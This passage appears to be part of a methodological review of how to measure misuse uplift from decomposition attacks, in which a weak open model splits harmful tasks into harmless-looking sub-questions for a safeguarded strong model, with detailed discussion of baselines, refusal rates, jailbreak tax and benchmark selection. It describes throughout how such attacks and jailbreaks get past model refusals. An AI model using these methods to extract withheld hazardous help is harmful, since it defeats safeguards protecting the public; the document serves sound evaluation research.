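On the code and script tasks, decomposing alone brought little or nothing, and the whole gain came from Opus's answers. On the tweets for one reader, Mistral gained almost 21 points without Opus. Using Opus added 3.7 more, which is about as large as the statistical uncertainty of the difference. An evaluator who compared only the first and third scores would attribute all 24 points of uplift to Opus. Opus contributed more when the same tweets had to work on two readers at once, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that a second model matters more on harder tasks.

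The results may differ between the tasks because the weak model was missing different things in each. In the tweet task, the prompt included the reader's history, so Mistral already had the specific information it needed and could benefit from working through it in several steps. This task was probably compute-limited for Mistral, as the previous section uses the term. But a small model that cannot write a working program gains little from using its own faulty program as a reference. Jones and colleagues did not test this explanation.

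The statistical uncertainties are also somewhat too small. Jones and colleagues report about 2 to 3 points for most of the code and tweet scores, which would be right for 300 independent items. But the items aren't independent, because three code items share each programming problem and the model wrote the tweets in groups of three. A difference of 33 points would still be statistically significant after any reasonable correction, but a difference of 8 points might not be.

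Jones and colleagues defend their grading by arguing that GPT-4's mistakes as a judge matter less for this control than for many comparisons, because the weak model writes the final output in both runs. This argument is less convincing for the code task, where the final program may keep much of Claude's code and GPT-4 may rate polished code too highly. In an image experiment, they labelled the results themselves without knowing how each image was made. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, produced acceptable nude images of people in unrealistic settings for 2% of the descriptions, whether it worked in one step or two. It reached 30% when it edited ordinary pictures by DALL-E 3, a safeguarded generator. The two-step control was not strictly a one-model run, because the original version of Stable Diffusion drew the pictures and a fine-tuned version edited them.

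Brown and colleagues object to the script tasks for a different reason. They report that newer strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not refuse the published examples, so an attacker with access to those models could ask for the script directly instead of decomposing the task. The older Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet did refuse nearly all of the script tasks, so the objection weakens the case for extending the results to later models more than it weakens the comparison itself.

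### A baseline that changes the sign

Mixtral's results on the code task show why evaluators need to report both baselines. With help from Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, Mixtral succeeded on 24.3% of the items. That is 1 point lower than its own single attempt (25.3%), but 8 points higher than when it ran the whole decomposition procedure alone (16.3%).

Both differences are correct, but they measure different things. The misuse uplift is how much access to Haiku improves the best result available to an attacker who already has Mixtral. It is −1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At least with this procedure, Haiku doesn't help the attacker, because asking Mixtral directly works just as well. The 8-point difference measures how much better Haiku's programs were as references than Mixtral's own. It is about 2.4 times its standard error if the items are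 independent, so it is probably real.

The two numbers are consistent if decomposition itself made Mixtral perform worse. Its score fell 9 points when it worked in two steps, and Haiku's better programs recovered 8 of them. Jones and colleagues do not explain the loss. Mixtral may have made mistakes in the ordinary program and copied them into the final version, whereas in a single attempt it may have written the program to fit the flaw from the start.

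Reporting only the 8 points would exaggerate the danger from Haiku, but reporting only the −1 would hide that Haiku's answers contained something useful, which a less wasteful procedure might exploit. A cautious estimate of uplift subtracts the higher of the weak model's two unaided scores. For Mistral 7B with Opus, that gives 49.7 − 24.3 = 25.4 points, rather than the 32.7 points implied by the one-model run. Even this estimate may be too high, since Mistral might score higher with a third method.

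The same problem could affect newer results. Brown and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scored 73% on their biology questions when asked directly and 73% with GPT-5's help. They compared the assisted score only with the direct one. GPT-5 may have contributed nothing, or decomposition may have lowered the score and GPT-5's answers made up the difference, as Haiku's seem to have done for Mixtral. Running the whole procedure with Qwen3-235B alone would distinguish between these explanations.

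### Computation or fewer refusals?

Jones and colleagues also tried the Claude models in the weak role. Claude 3 Haiku produced a working script for 3.8% of the hacking tasks in a single attempt and for 10.8% when it decomposed the tasks alone. Its refusal rate also fell, from 85.4% to 55.4%, so the improvement may not be due only to the extra computation.

A short calculation helps to separate the two effects. Of the 130 tasks, Haiku responded to 19 in a single attempt and to 58 after decomposition. It succeeded on 5 and 14 of them respectively:

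| Haiku's method | Tasks answered | Working scripts | Share of answers that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Decomposing alone | 58 | 14 | 24% |

If the extra computation had made Haiku a better programmer, a larger share of its answers would probably have worked. The share stayed about the same, so fewer refusals are enough to explain the whole gain. Computation may still have played a part, because if the 39 additional answers were to harder tasks, Haiku could have improved without the share rising. Also, 5 successes out of 19 gives only a very rough estimate of the share.

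The measure of refusal is also crude. Jones and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal unless it started the way a Python script normally does, so an answer that opened with a sentence of explanation would count as a refusal. The three finished scripts may have shown Haiku the expected format as well as making it less likely to refuse. Either way, the gain would not come from more reasoning about the task.

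This refusal effect can also inflate the uplift credited to a strong model. With Opus answering the related tasks, Haiku succeeded on 13.1% of the original ones. That is 9.3 points above its single attempt but only 2.3 points, or three scripts, above its result when it answered the related tasks itself. The same-model control removes most of the refusal effect if the weak model refuses about equally often in both decomposition runs, as Haiku did (55.4% alone and 52.3% with Opus).

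For Llama 2 70B, by contrast, refusals cannot explain the gain from the second model. In the code experiment, Llama refused 46.3% of the items in a single attempt, 3.0% when it decomposed them alone and 1.7% with Opus. Decomposing the items alone removed most refusals but raised its success rate only from 2.0% to 3.3%, while Opus's programs raised it to 42.7%.

The control can also be run with a strong model in every role. Claude 3 Opus still scored 0% on the code task because it refused to add the security flaw, even to its own program. Decomposition alone did not get the harmful step past its safeguards, so the attack needed a weak model for that step.

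### The control on the BSD questions

Jones and colleagues used at most three sub-tasks per task in their experiments. Brown and colleagues ran a one-model version with up to twelve, using Qwen2.5-7B to split the question, answer the sub-questions and choose the final answer. This version scored 27.6% with three sub-questions, 29.2% with six, 33.2% with nine and 30.4% with twelve. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the procedure alone seems to have added about 3 to 8 points. The gain did not rise steadily with the number of sub-questions.

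Subtracting these scores from the assisted ones would show what a strong model adds if the settings matched perfectly, but they do not. Brown and colleagues do not name the question set for the one-model test, though it was very likely the BSD biology questions. All four scores are multiples of 0.4, which is what 250 answers would produce, and their main experiments ran 50 biology questions five times. The scores are also near chance, as expected on questions selected to defeat this model.

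The number of sub-questions is a more serious mismatch. The assisted attacks were limited to twelve calls to the strong model per task, but Brown and colleagues do not state how many sub-questions their standard version used. The number of runs may also differ. They report a score of 45.3% for GPT-5, which is impossible with 250 answers but fits 68 correct answers out of 150, or three runs of the 50 questions. As a precaution against this uncertainty, the next table compares every assisted score with the best of the four one-model scores.

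| Model that answers the sub-questions | Score | Lead over the best one-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B itself, nine sub-questions | 33.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.6% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 12.1 points |
| o3 | 52.0% | 18.8 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 19.6 points |
| o1-preview | 60.4% | 27.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 35.2 points |
| o3-mini | 82.0% | 48.8 points |

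The differences in settings are unlikely to explain a lead of 35 or 49 points. GPT-4o and o3-mini almost certainly supplied something that Qwen could not produce by answering its own sub-questions. The leads of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are less certain, partly because the margin of error is wide with only 50 questions.

The choice of control run also matters a great deal for GPT-5. If Qwen's direct score was 25%, GPT-5's help raised it by about 20 points. The procedure itself accounts for about an eighth of this gain if the three-question run is the control, and two fifths if the nine-question run is. Evaluators could avoid this ambiguity by using the same number of sub-questions in both runs and reporting that number.

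GPT-5 gave less help than GPT-4o, although it is newer and generally more capable, so the table should not be read as a ranking of the strong models' knowledge. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of its sub-questions. Qwen has no comparable safeguards and presumably answered nearly all of its sub-questions, so the one-model run had more answered calls than the GPT-5 run. This makes GPT-5's lead over the one-model run harder to attribute to the number of useful calls.

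Brown and colleagues had a different reason for running the one-model test. They had trained a second copy of Qwen on harmless examples to write better sub-questions, and wanted to check that the training had not simply made it better at answering questions. When the trained copy split the questions and the ordinary Qwen did the rest, the scores were nearly the same as before, at 29.6%, 31.2% and 32.4% with three, six and nine sub-questions.

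The improved attack, which also used more sub-questions, usually did better than the standard one when a strong model answered. The score rose from 52.0% to 68.8% with o3 and from 52.8% to 65.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell slightly with o3-mini, from 82.0% to 81.2%. Better splitting thus seems to have helped mainly by getting more useful answers from a strong model, while Qwen could not answer the better questions well enough for them to matter.

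### Equal calls are not equal computation

The same-model control equalises the number of calls, but a call to a strong model usually uses far more computation than a call to a weak one. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of a model's active parameters. A model with ten times as many active parameters that writes five times as many tokens therefore uses about fifty times as much computation per call. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of GPT-5 and o3, so evaluators cannot calculate the ratio for these models. Both models also reason at length before they reply, which adds tokens that the attacker may never see.

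Longer answers also give the weak model more computation in the last step, and the difference in length can be large. Jones and colleagues excluded the Llama 2 models from the script experiment because Claude's solutions would not fit in their context windows. Evaluators can limit answer length in both runs, though a strict limit may remove useful content from the strong model's replies.

Brown and colleagues tell the weak model to reason step by step when it combines the answers. A one-model run includes the same instruction, so subtracting its score removes the benefit of that reasoning. It also removes much of any benefit from related facts that help the weak model recall what it already knows.

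### A handicap for the weak model

Even at equal computation, a low score in the control would not show that extra computation can't help a weak model, because decomposition may be a poor way for the model to use it. Mistral 7B and Mixtral both scored lower on the code task when they decomposed it than when they answered once. They might still benefit from using additional computation in other ways, such as making several independent attempts and testing the results.

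The procedure also requires the sub-questions to look harmless, because otherwise the strong model would refuse them. In the script experiment, for instance, Mistral solved three harmless tasks related to the original and then had to attempt the original all at once. An attacker using only a weak model that complies with harmful requests has no reason to accept this restriction. They could split the task in whatever way is most useful and have the model answer the harmful parts directly.

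If the one-model run scores as high as the assisted run, the strong model was unnecessary for that gain, even if the procedure is inefficient. The tweets for one reader come close to this case. If the one-model run scores much lower, evaluators can conclude that the strong model's answers were better than the weak model's own, but the weak model might still have succeeded by using the same budget differently.

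A large difference also doesn't show that the helper had to be a frontier model. On the code task, Mistral 7B scored 42.0% with Haiku, 40.0% with Claude 3 Sonnet and 49.7% with Opus. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0%, 39.3% and 42.7% with the same helpers. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, provided most of the benefit in both cases. If an unrestricted model of Haiku's ability were available, an attacker could use it to write the ordinary programs, and restricting Opus would prevent relatively little. Evaluators can test this by running the control with helpers of increasing ability, including the best open-weight models.

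### Reasoning and stored facts in the same answer

The strong model's answers contain the results of its reasoning as well as facts stored from training. Suppose a sub-question asks for the boiling point of a salt solution. The strong model might reproduce the value from its training data or calculate it from a formula and constants that the weak model can also produce. Either way, the reply contains the same number and helps the weak model equally.

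This sub-question is information-limited for a weak model that can neither recall nor derive the value, and compute-limited for one that knows the formula but makes mistakes when it answers quickly. The same-model control gives a positive difference in both cases. It replaces the strong model's knowledge, reasoning and accuracy together, so it cannot show which of them the weak model lacked.

In the code experiment, the strong model contributed mostly skill. The programming problems were at the level of an advanced university course, and Claude's advantage was that its programs worked. The BSD biology questions may depend more on specialised facts, but their scores don't show whether the strong model mainly contributed facts or skill. The highest assisted score came from o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI built for reasoning. This could be because Qwen lacked reasoning ability, or only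 because o3-mini refused less, since Brown and colleagues found it highly prone to misuse under every attack they tried.

To separate knowledge from reasoning, evaluators would need to examine the sub-answers. They could extract the facts from the strong model's replies and test whether the weak model can produce each one when given more time to reason. If it can, that would suggest the weak model had lacked computation. If it still cannot, the fact may be missing from its training or, as in the recall experiments, stored in a form the model could not recall.

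## Testing the procedure on questions the strong model answers readily

The same-model control changes the model that answers the sub-questions. Evaluators can also keep both models and run the decomposition procedure on a *control benchmark*, a set of questions that the strong model answers without refusing. An attack that works by getting around refusals should help little there, whereas a generally effective way to use test-time compute should still raise scores. Brown and colleagues used this control to argue that the strong model's answers, rather than the extra computation, produced the gains on their BSD questions. Their results support a weaker conclusion, mainly because they compared the assisted weak model with the strong model rather than with the weak model alone.

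### Why WMDP can serve as a control

The control questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced as a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions. The version in that paper has 4,157 questions, and the version that *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes has 3,668. The benchmark's original purpose was to check whether developers had removed such knowledge from a model without damaging its other abilities.

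To avoid publishing dangerous information, the WMDP question writers asked about "precursors, neighbors, and components" of it. Someone planning an attack might need to know these things, but so do many students and researchers, so strong models readily answer the questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 90% of the BSD questions. Other models also rarely refuse WMDP questions. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the other three open-weight models refused none.

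WMDP is also close to BSD in subject and format. GPT-4.1 wrote the first candidate questions for BSD by making WMDP questions more dangerous while keeping their topics, and questions in both sets have four answer choices. A control benchmark of history questions, for example, would differ from BSD in many more ways.

The two sets still test somewhat different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the chemistry part of WMDP does not measure whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task. A decomposition attack is such a task, so a model could answer WMDP questions correctly and still be bad at splitting them up or combining the replies.

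### Opposite results on two sets of questions

In the experiment, Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model, split each question into sub-questions, GPT-4.1 answered them, and Mixtral combined the answers. Both models are now old. On the BSD biology questions, accuracy rose steadily as Mixtral divided each question into more parts. On the WMDP biology questions, the same procedure consistently scored lower than GPT-4.1 did when given the whole question directly. Brown and colleagues plot the scores but describe only their direction in the text.

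| | BSD biology | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models asked directly | Mostly refuse | Almost always answer |
| Baseline in the experiment | Mixtral without GPT-4.1's answers | GPT-4.1 asked directly |
| Result of decomposition | Rises with the number of sub-questions | Stays below the baseline |

On BSD the baseline is a weak model without help, and on WMDP it is the strong model, so the two results do not measure the same difference. The researchers had a practical reason for using different baselines, since a strong model that refuses nearly everything makes a poor baseline on BSD.

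### The argument and its assumptions

Brown and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A generally effective way to use test-time compute would also help on questions that the strong model is willing to answer.
2. On WMDP, decomposition does not help and even lowers accuracy.
3. Decomposition is therefore not a generally effective way to use test-time compute.
4. The gains on BSD therefore come from the strong model's answers.

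They word the conclusion cautiously, as something the results suggest. Even so, each step needs an assumption that could be wrong.

Step 1 assumes that a good method helps nearly everywhere, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefits of extra computation vary widely between benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps little on factual questions. WMDP mostly tests knowledge, so a method that uses extra computation well on difficult reasoning problems might not raise WMDP scores at all.

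The step from 3 to 4 assumes that a method that fails on WMDP would also fail on BSD unless the strong model contributed something. But a method can be useless on average and still help with one kind of question. Brown and colleagues have better evidence for their conclusion in the same experiment. When Mixtral answered the sub-questions itself, its accuracy on BSD did not improve with more of them.

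Step 2 has the most serious problem. "Does not help" is true only in comparison with GPT-4.1, which nobody in this experiment was trying to improve.

### A baseline that cannot separate the explanations

The formula for misuse uplift compares the weak model's performance with and without help, and does not include the strong model's own score. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes of measuring all the relevant success rates on a control benchmark. Differences are in percentage points.

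| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model asked directly | 65% | 65% |
| Weak model decomposing alone | 68% | 77% |
| Weak model with the strong model's answers | 78% | 78% |
| Strong model asked directly | 85% | 85% |
| Effect of the procedure, including its computation | +3 | +12 |
| Effect of the strong model's answers | +10 | +1 |
| Assisted weak model minus strong model | −7 | −7 |

In both cases, the weak model gains 13 points from decomposition but still scores 7 points below the strong model. In case A, 3 of the 13 points come from the procedure and 10 from the strong model's answers. In case B, 12 come from the procedure, the explanation for the gain that the control is supposed to exclude. An evaluator who saw only the scores of 78% and 85% could not tell which case was true.

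A proper test of decomposition as a use of computation would hold the model constant. Evaluators could have the strong model split the question, answer the parts and combine them, then compare the result with the same model's direct answer. Suppose it scored 87% this way in case A, 2 points higher than when it answered directly. Decomposition would then be mildly useful for the strong model. The assisted weak model would score 9 points below that 87%, because a weaker model had written the sub-questions and drawn the conclusion. The comparison in the WMDP experiment adds these two effects, $+2 - 9 = -7$, and the sum looks like evidence against decomposition.

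The same ambiguity affects Brown and colleagues' criticism of earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, which measured leakage on WMDP questions. Brown and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor stand-in for misuse because strong models answer its questions directly and decomposition lowers accuracy on them. They are right about attackers, who don't need a roundabout procedure to get an answer that the strong model gives on request. But the weak model may still have learned something from the strong model's answers. Glukhov and colleagues measured how much the weak model's belief in the correct option changed, and that measure can show a large gain even where asking the strong model directly would have worked better.

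### Easy questions leave little to gain

Using the weak model's own score as the baseline would remove this ambiguity, but a gain would still be hard to detect on WMDP because many models that an attacker could download already do well on it. The four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on the biology questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 of these questions. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.5%, the 70-billion version 79.2% and the 405-billion version 82.8%. If help from the largest version brought the smallest up to its level, the uplift would be only 13.3 points.

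BSD leaves far more room for improvement. The small Qwen model scored close to 25%, and the evaluators kept only questions on which the strong helpful-only models that supplied the answer key agreed. A perfect assistant could therefore raise the small model's score by about 75 points.

Any procedure that changes a model's answers can also spoil correct ones. Let $g$ be the share of the weak model's wrong answers that the procedure corrects and $\ell$ the share of its right answers that the procedure ruins. The change in the score is then

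$$r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}} = g\,(1 - r_{\text{weak}}) - \ell\, r_{\text{weak}}.$$

Suppose that $g$ is 40% and $\ell$ is 10% on both sets of questions:

| Weak model's score alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers ruined | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 points | 2.5 points | +27.5 |
| 65% | 14 points | 6.5 points | +7.5 |
| 80% | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| 85% | 6 points | 8.5 points | −2.5 |

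The procedure is equally good in every row, but it looks powerful on difficult questions and useless or harmful on easy ones. The calculation is the same whether the corrections come from the strong model's knowledge or from extra computation by the weak model. Either source could therefore produce a gain on BSD and a loss on WMDP, even if the evaluators had used the weak model as the baseline both times.

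Real values of $g$ and $\ell$ would probably differ between the two sets, because the sets seem to require different abilities. Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse and compared their ranking on each set with their ranking on a general measure of biology ability. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.94 for BSD and 0.11 for WMDP biology. With only ten models, the lower figure is very uncertain. It may also reflect scores being close together near the top of an easy test, since the Llama models improved clearly with size. Still, the gap between the two correlations is a reason not to assume that a result on one set holds for the other.

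Whole WMDP questions may also resemble the pieces of harmful tasks more than the tasks themselves, since they were deliberately written to cover components of hazardous information. When Brown and colleagues mapped the internal activity of a small Llama model as it read various questions, the sub-questions of BSD items mostly landed near WMDP questions. A two-dimensional map is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how WMDP was built. Splitting a question that is already a small piece may only add opportunities for error.

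### Where answers get lost

The assisted weak model can fall short of the strong model even if the strong model answers every sub-question correctly. The sub-questions may leave out a detail the answer depends on. A weak model that doesn't understand a topic may also ask about the wrong part of it, or misread a correct reply when it makes the final choice. The strong model avoids these errors when it sees the whole question, because it can identify which facts matter.

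These losses must occur on BSD as well, but they are hidden there because the baseline is the weak model's score. If a weak model starts at 25% and reaches 60% with help, the result looks like a pure gain, even though a strong model willing to answer might have scored 95%. The loss is visible on WMDP because the strong model's own score is available. Decomposition may well "hurt" on both sets, compared with what the strong model could do if it were willing.

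An additional experiment by Brown and colleagues supports this. They produced 126 easier biology questions that were difficult for a very small Qwen model but that Llama 3.1 8B, which served as the strong model, could largely answer. Llama scored 40% when queried directly with its safeguards in place, while the decomposition attack scored 84%. A copy of Llama that the researchers had trained to stop refusing did better than any of the attacks. So decomposition recovered most, but not all, of the ability that Llama's refusals had hidden.

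This experiment also suggests the best defence of the WMDP control. GPT-4.1 answered several sub-questions for every WMDP question, yet the pair of models still did worse than a single direct answer from GPT-4.1. So there is no sign that splitting up the work lets the pair exceed what the strong model can do alone. If many calls to GPT-4.1 generally improved performance, the pair should have beaten its direct answers on at least some part of WMDP, although GPT-4.1 may have scored too close to the maximum for a small advantage to show. The natural reading of a high assisted score on BSD is then that the strong model could already answer many of the questions but withheld the answers, and that the attack recovered some of them.

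That is useful to a developer because it implies that asking a helpful-only version of the strong model directly gives a reasonable upper estimate of what this kind of attack can extract. But case B shows that this estimate doesn't measure how much of the assisted score the weak model could have reached alone.

### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Evaluators usually don't know what a safeguarded model would score on the questions it refuses. They can test a helpful-only version if they have one, but harmful questions often lack checkable answers. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both difficulties by starting with harmless questions that have known answers. They measured a model's normal score, made the model refuse those questions, and then tried eight *jailbreaks*, or ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Because they knew the normal score, they could calculate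 how much each jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy.

Besides the WMDP questions, the experiments used 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of competition problems at several levels of difficulty. The model was made to refuse these questions either by an instruction not to answer on the topic or by further training on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school problems under the instruction and 95.5% after the training. The 8-billion-parameter version refused only 69.5% under the instruction.

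Training a model to refuse might damage its abilities, in which case no jailbreak could restore the normal score. The researchers checked this by giving the smaller Llama 1,425 questions on the humanities and social sciences. It scored 83.6% before they trained it to refuse mathematics, 84.6% afterwards and 84.1% with the instruction. A simple counter-instruction also restored the normal scores on biology and mathematics, so the model still had those abilities.

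In another version, the researchers relied on safeguards a model already had. They reworded school problems to mention dangerous subjects while leaving the arithmetic unchanged, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the reworded problems. Strange wording might itself make a problem harder, so they also wrote a baseline version with unusual but harmless subjects. This seems to have mattered, because Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.1% on the ordinary school problems but only 52.0% on the harmless rewordings. Without this baseline, an evaluator could have blamed the jailbreaks for errors caused by the wording.

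Nikolić and colleagues call the lost share of accuracy the *jailbreak tax*:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}.$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak is calculated only from questions that the model answered, so a failure to overcome the refusals does not count as a wrong answer. The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% on the school problems. One of the most damaging methods had another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. It used much more computation than the simple counter-instruction and got far worse answers, so a procedure that uses a lot of computation can lose more accuracy than the extra computation adds.

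They found no clear relationship between the tax and the difficulty of the problems. Two of the methods lost the largest share of their accuracy on the school problems, the easiest mathematics in the study. If the loss from decomposition is as unpredictable as the loss from these jailbreaks, an evaluator could not reliably correct the BSD scores using the loss measured on easy questions in the WMDP control.

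The tax has weaknesses of its own. It compares normal accuracy on all the questions with accuracy after the jailbreak on only those that got an answer, which for some methods was fewer than a fifth of the WMDP questions. If a jailbreak works mostly on easy questions, the tax will look too small. The multiple-choice format also limits how large the tax can be. Llama 3.1 70B normally scored 79.2% on these questions and would still score 25% by guessing, so a jailbreak that destroyed all of its knowledge would show a tax of about 68%.

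None of the eight methods was a decomposition attack with a separate weak model. Evaluators who apply the design to such an attack also need to report the weak model's own score. In case A above, the attack closed 13 of the 20 points between the weak model's unaided 65% and the strong model's 85%. The tax would be 8%, because $(85 - 78)/85 \approx 0.08$, which would suggest that the attack recovered 92% of the strong model's ability. This would overstate the attack's effect, because the weak model's unaided score would already correspond to a tax of only 24%.

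The refusals would also need to be narrower. A model that refuses all biology questions would refuse the harmless-looking sub-questions too, so the attack would fail for a reason that has little to do with real safeguards. Evaluators would have to train the model to refuse one group of questions but still answer related ones. They could then run the same attack on the same questions with the refusals switched on and off. This would be a more controlled comparison than BSD against WMDP, which differ in much more than how often strong models refuse.

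### What a better control set would need

A question set that matched BSD more closely would cover similar subjects in the same format. It would be hard enough that the weak model scored near chance, while the strong model scored much higher when asked directly. Its questions would require several facts or steps, so that splitting them up made sense. WMDP has suitable subjects and the right format but is too easy for many weak models.

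LAB-Bench, which Brown and colleagues compared with BSD, is a promising candidate for this test. It is a collection of biology research tasks on subjects such as scientific papers, DNA sequences and laboratory protocols. Models' results on BSD resembled their results on LAB-Bench much more than those on WMDP. Strong models should answer most LAB-Bench questions readily because the tasks are ordinary research work. Evaluators could run the weak model alone, the one-model procedure, the assisted procedure and the strong model alone on these questions. This would show, without using any harmful content, whether decomposition by itself helps on difficult biology questions.

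For that purpose, the strong model would not have to refuse the questions, because it never receives a whole question during a decomposition attack. Refusals of sub-questions do affect the result, however. Brown and colleagues report that strong models sometimes refuse the sub-questions in their attacks, and such refusals would presumably be rarer on LAB-Bench. Evaluators could imitate these refusals by withholding some of the strong model's answers at random. This would be imperfect, because strong models probably refuse the sub-questions closest to the harmful goal most often, and those may also be the most useful ones.

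The ideal control questions would therefore be difficult, harmless and prone to refusal, but such questions are rare. Brown and colleagues looked for them among difficult academic questions and found none that were both hard for models and refused by them. Developers try to train models not to refuse harmless questions, so a well-tuned model should refuse few of them. Separate safety filters do block some legitimate requests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a small test in which four filters each blocked between 11 and 22 of 40 legitimate biology tasks. But a legitimate task that sets off a biosecurity filter is likely to be close to a dangerous subject, and experts may disagree about whether it is harmless. Artificial refusals avoid that dispute because evaluators can choose questions that nobody considers dangerous and decide which ones the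 model refuses.

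## How question selection and refusals distort the baseline

An error of 10 points in the weak model's baseline changes the measured uplift by 10 points, even if the evaluators match compute perfectly. Such errors could come from the way Brown and colleagues built their BSD questions or from the weak model's refusals.

### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

The researchers ran GPT-4.1's candidate questions through three automatic filters, one for each of their criteria. These are the counts for biology:

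| Step | Test | Questions left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | GPT-4.1 makes WMDP questions more dangerous | 4,800 | – |
| Agreement | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all choose the same answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Refusal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses the question | 1,227 | 30% |
| Difficulty | Weak models answer wrongly in at least 4 of 5 runs | 50 | 4% |

The researchers kept about 1% of the candidate questions. An appendix gives a different total of 7,500 candidates, in rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500. Those rounds yielded 15, 26 and 16 questions, and the researchers removed the 7 that most resembled others, which left 50, or 0.7% of the candidates.

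The difficulty filter, which used Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, removed 96% of the questions that reached it. Random guessing would have removed far fewer, so these two models must have been able to answer most of the questions that Claude refused. A refusal by Claude is therefore poor evidence that a question is too hard for a small open-weight model.

The refusal filter used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude's low score under direct querying is partly a result of the selection. The filter may also make Claude look less helpful in decomposition attacks than it would on questions chosen with another model, because the sub-questions of a task Claude refuses are probably closer than average to what Claude was trained to avoid.

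### Bad luck that looks like ignorance

A weak model can fail a question four times out of five because it doesn't know the answer, or because it guessed and was unlucky. If it guesses blindly among four options, the probability of at least four failures in five runs is

$$0.75^5 + 5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^4 \approx 0.237 + 0.396 = 0.633.$$

Of the questions on which the model guesses, 63% pass the filter. The model answered each of these correctly at most once in five runs, averaging 12.5%. If the evaluators run the same questions again, the model scores 25%, because its bad luck on the earlier runs doesn't carry over.

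Suppose the evaluators take the weak model's baseline from the runs they used for selection and measure the assisted score on new runs. A strong model that contributed nothing would then appear to provide 12.5 points of uplift. The error is larger for questions that the weak model can often answer. If it has a probability $p$ of being right on each run, its expected score on the selection runs of a surviving question is $p/(1+4p)$:

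| Chance of a correct answer per run | Chance of passing the filter | Score on selection runs | Score on new runs | False uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| 25% | 63% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| 50% | 19% | 17% | 50% | 33 points |
| 80% | 0.7% | 19% | 80% | 61 points |

The score on the selection runs cannot exceed 20%, whatever the model knows, because the filter allows at most one correct answer in five.

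Brown and colleagues do not state whether their baseline came from new runs. It probably did, since they describe Qwen2.5-7B's score as near random guessing, which is 25%, and a guessing model would have scored about half that on the selection runs. Evaluators can easily remove the doubt by discarding the selection runs, asking the weak model every surviving question again, and reporting that they did so.

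The weak model may do better than chance on new runs. Suppose that, of the questions reaching the difficulty filter, the model answers 1,150 correctly 80% of the time and guesses on another 77. About 8 of the easier questions would pass the filter because the model was unlucky, along with about 49 of those it guesses on. On new runs, the model would score about 33% on the surviving questions, instead of the 25% expected from guessing. These numbers are invented, but they fit a filter that rejects 96% of its input.

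Such an effect would matter for the one-model procedure, in which Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% (differences that may be noise). If Qwen's direct score on new runs was really 30%, answering its own sub-questions barely improved its score. Reporting an exact direct score from new runs would again solve the problem.

However, new runs do not remove every effect of the selection. The surviving questions match the particular knowledge gaps of Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral. Another model of equal ability would have different gaps and probably score higher, so an attacker using that model would gain less from the same help. Evaluators could filter the questions with one weak model and measure uplift with a different one of similar ability.

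### When strong models agree on a wrong answer

BSD's answer key marks an option as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, and no human expert wrote the key. Agreement is useful evidence if the models make independent mistakes, since three models guessing at random among four options would all agree only one time in sixteen. But language models learn from overlapping data, and a popular misconception or a tempting wrong option can mislead all three.

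The difficulty filter can greatly increase the share of questions with such errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the 1,227 questions that reached the filter, or about 25, and the weak models know the true answers. The evaluators would mark those answers as failures on every run, so all 25 questions would pass the filter. In a final set of 50, half of the keys would then be wrong. This is close to the worst case, because weak models often share the mistakes of strong ones, and if a weak model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the filter would remove the question as too easy.

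An error in the answer key can bias uplift in either direction. If the strong model makes the same error, its answers may lead the weak model away from the correct option and towards the keyed one, which the evaluators count as uplift. If the strong model has the correct answer, good help lowers the score. The first case is more likely when the strong model helped to set the key, as GPT-4.1 did before it served as the strong model in the experiment that varied the number of sub-questions. The difficulty filter had also used Mixtral, the weak model in that experiment.

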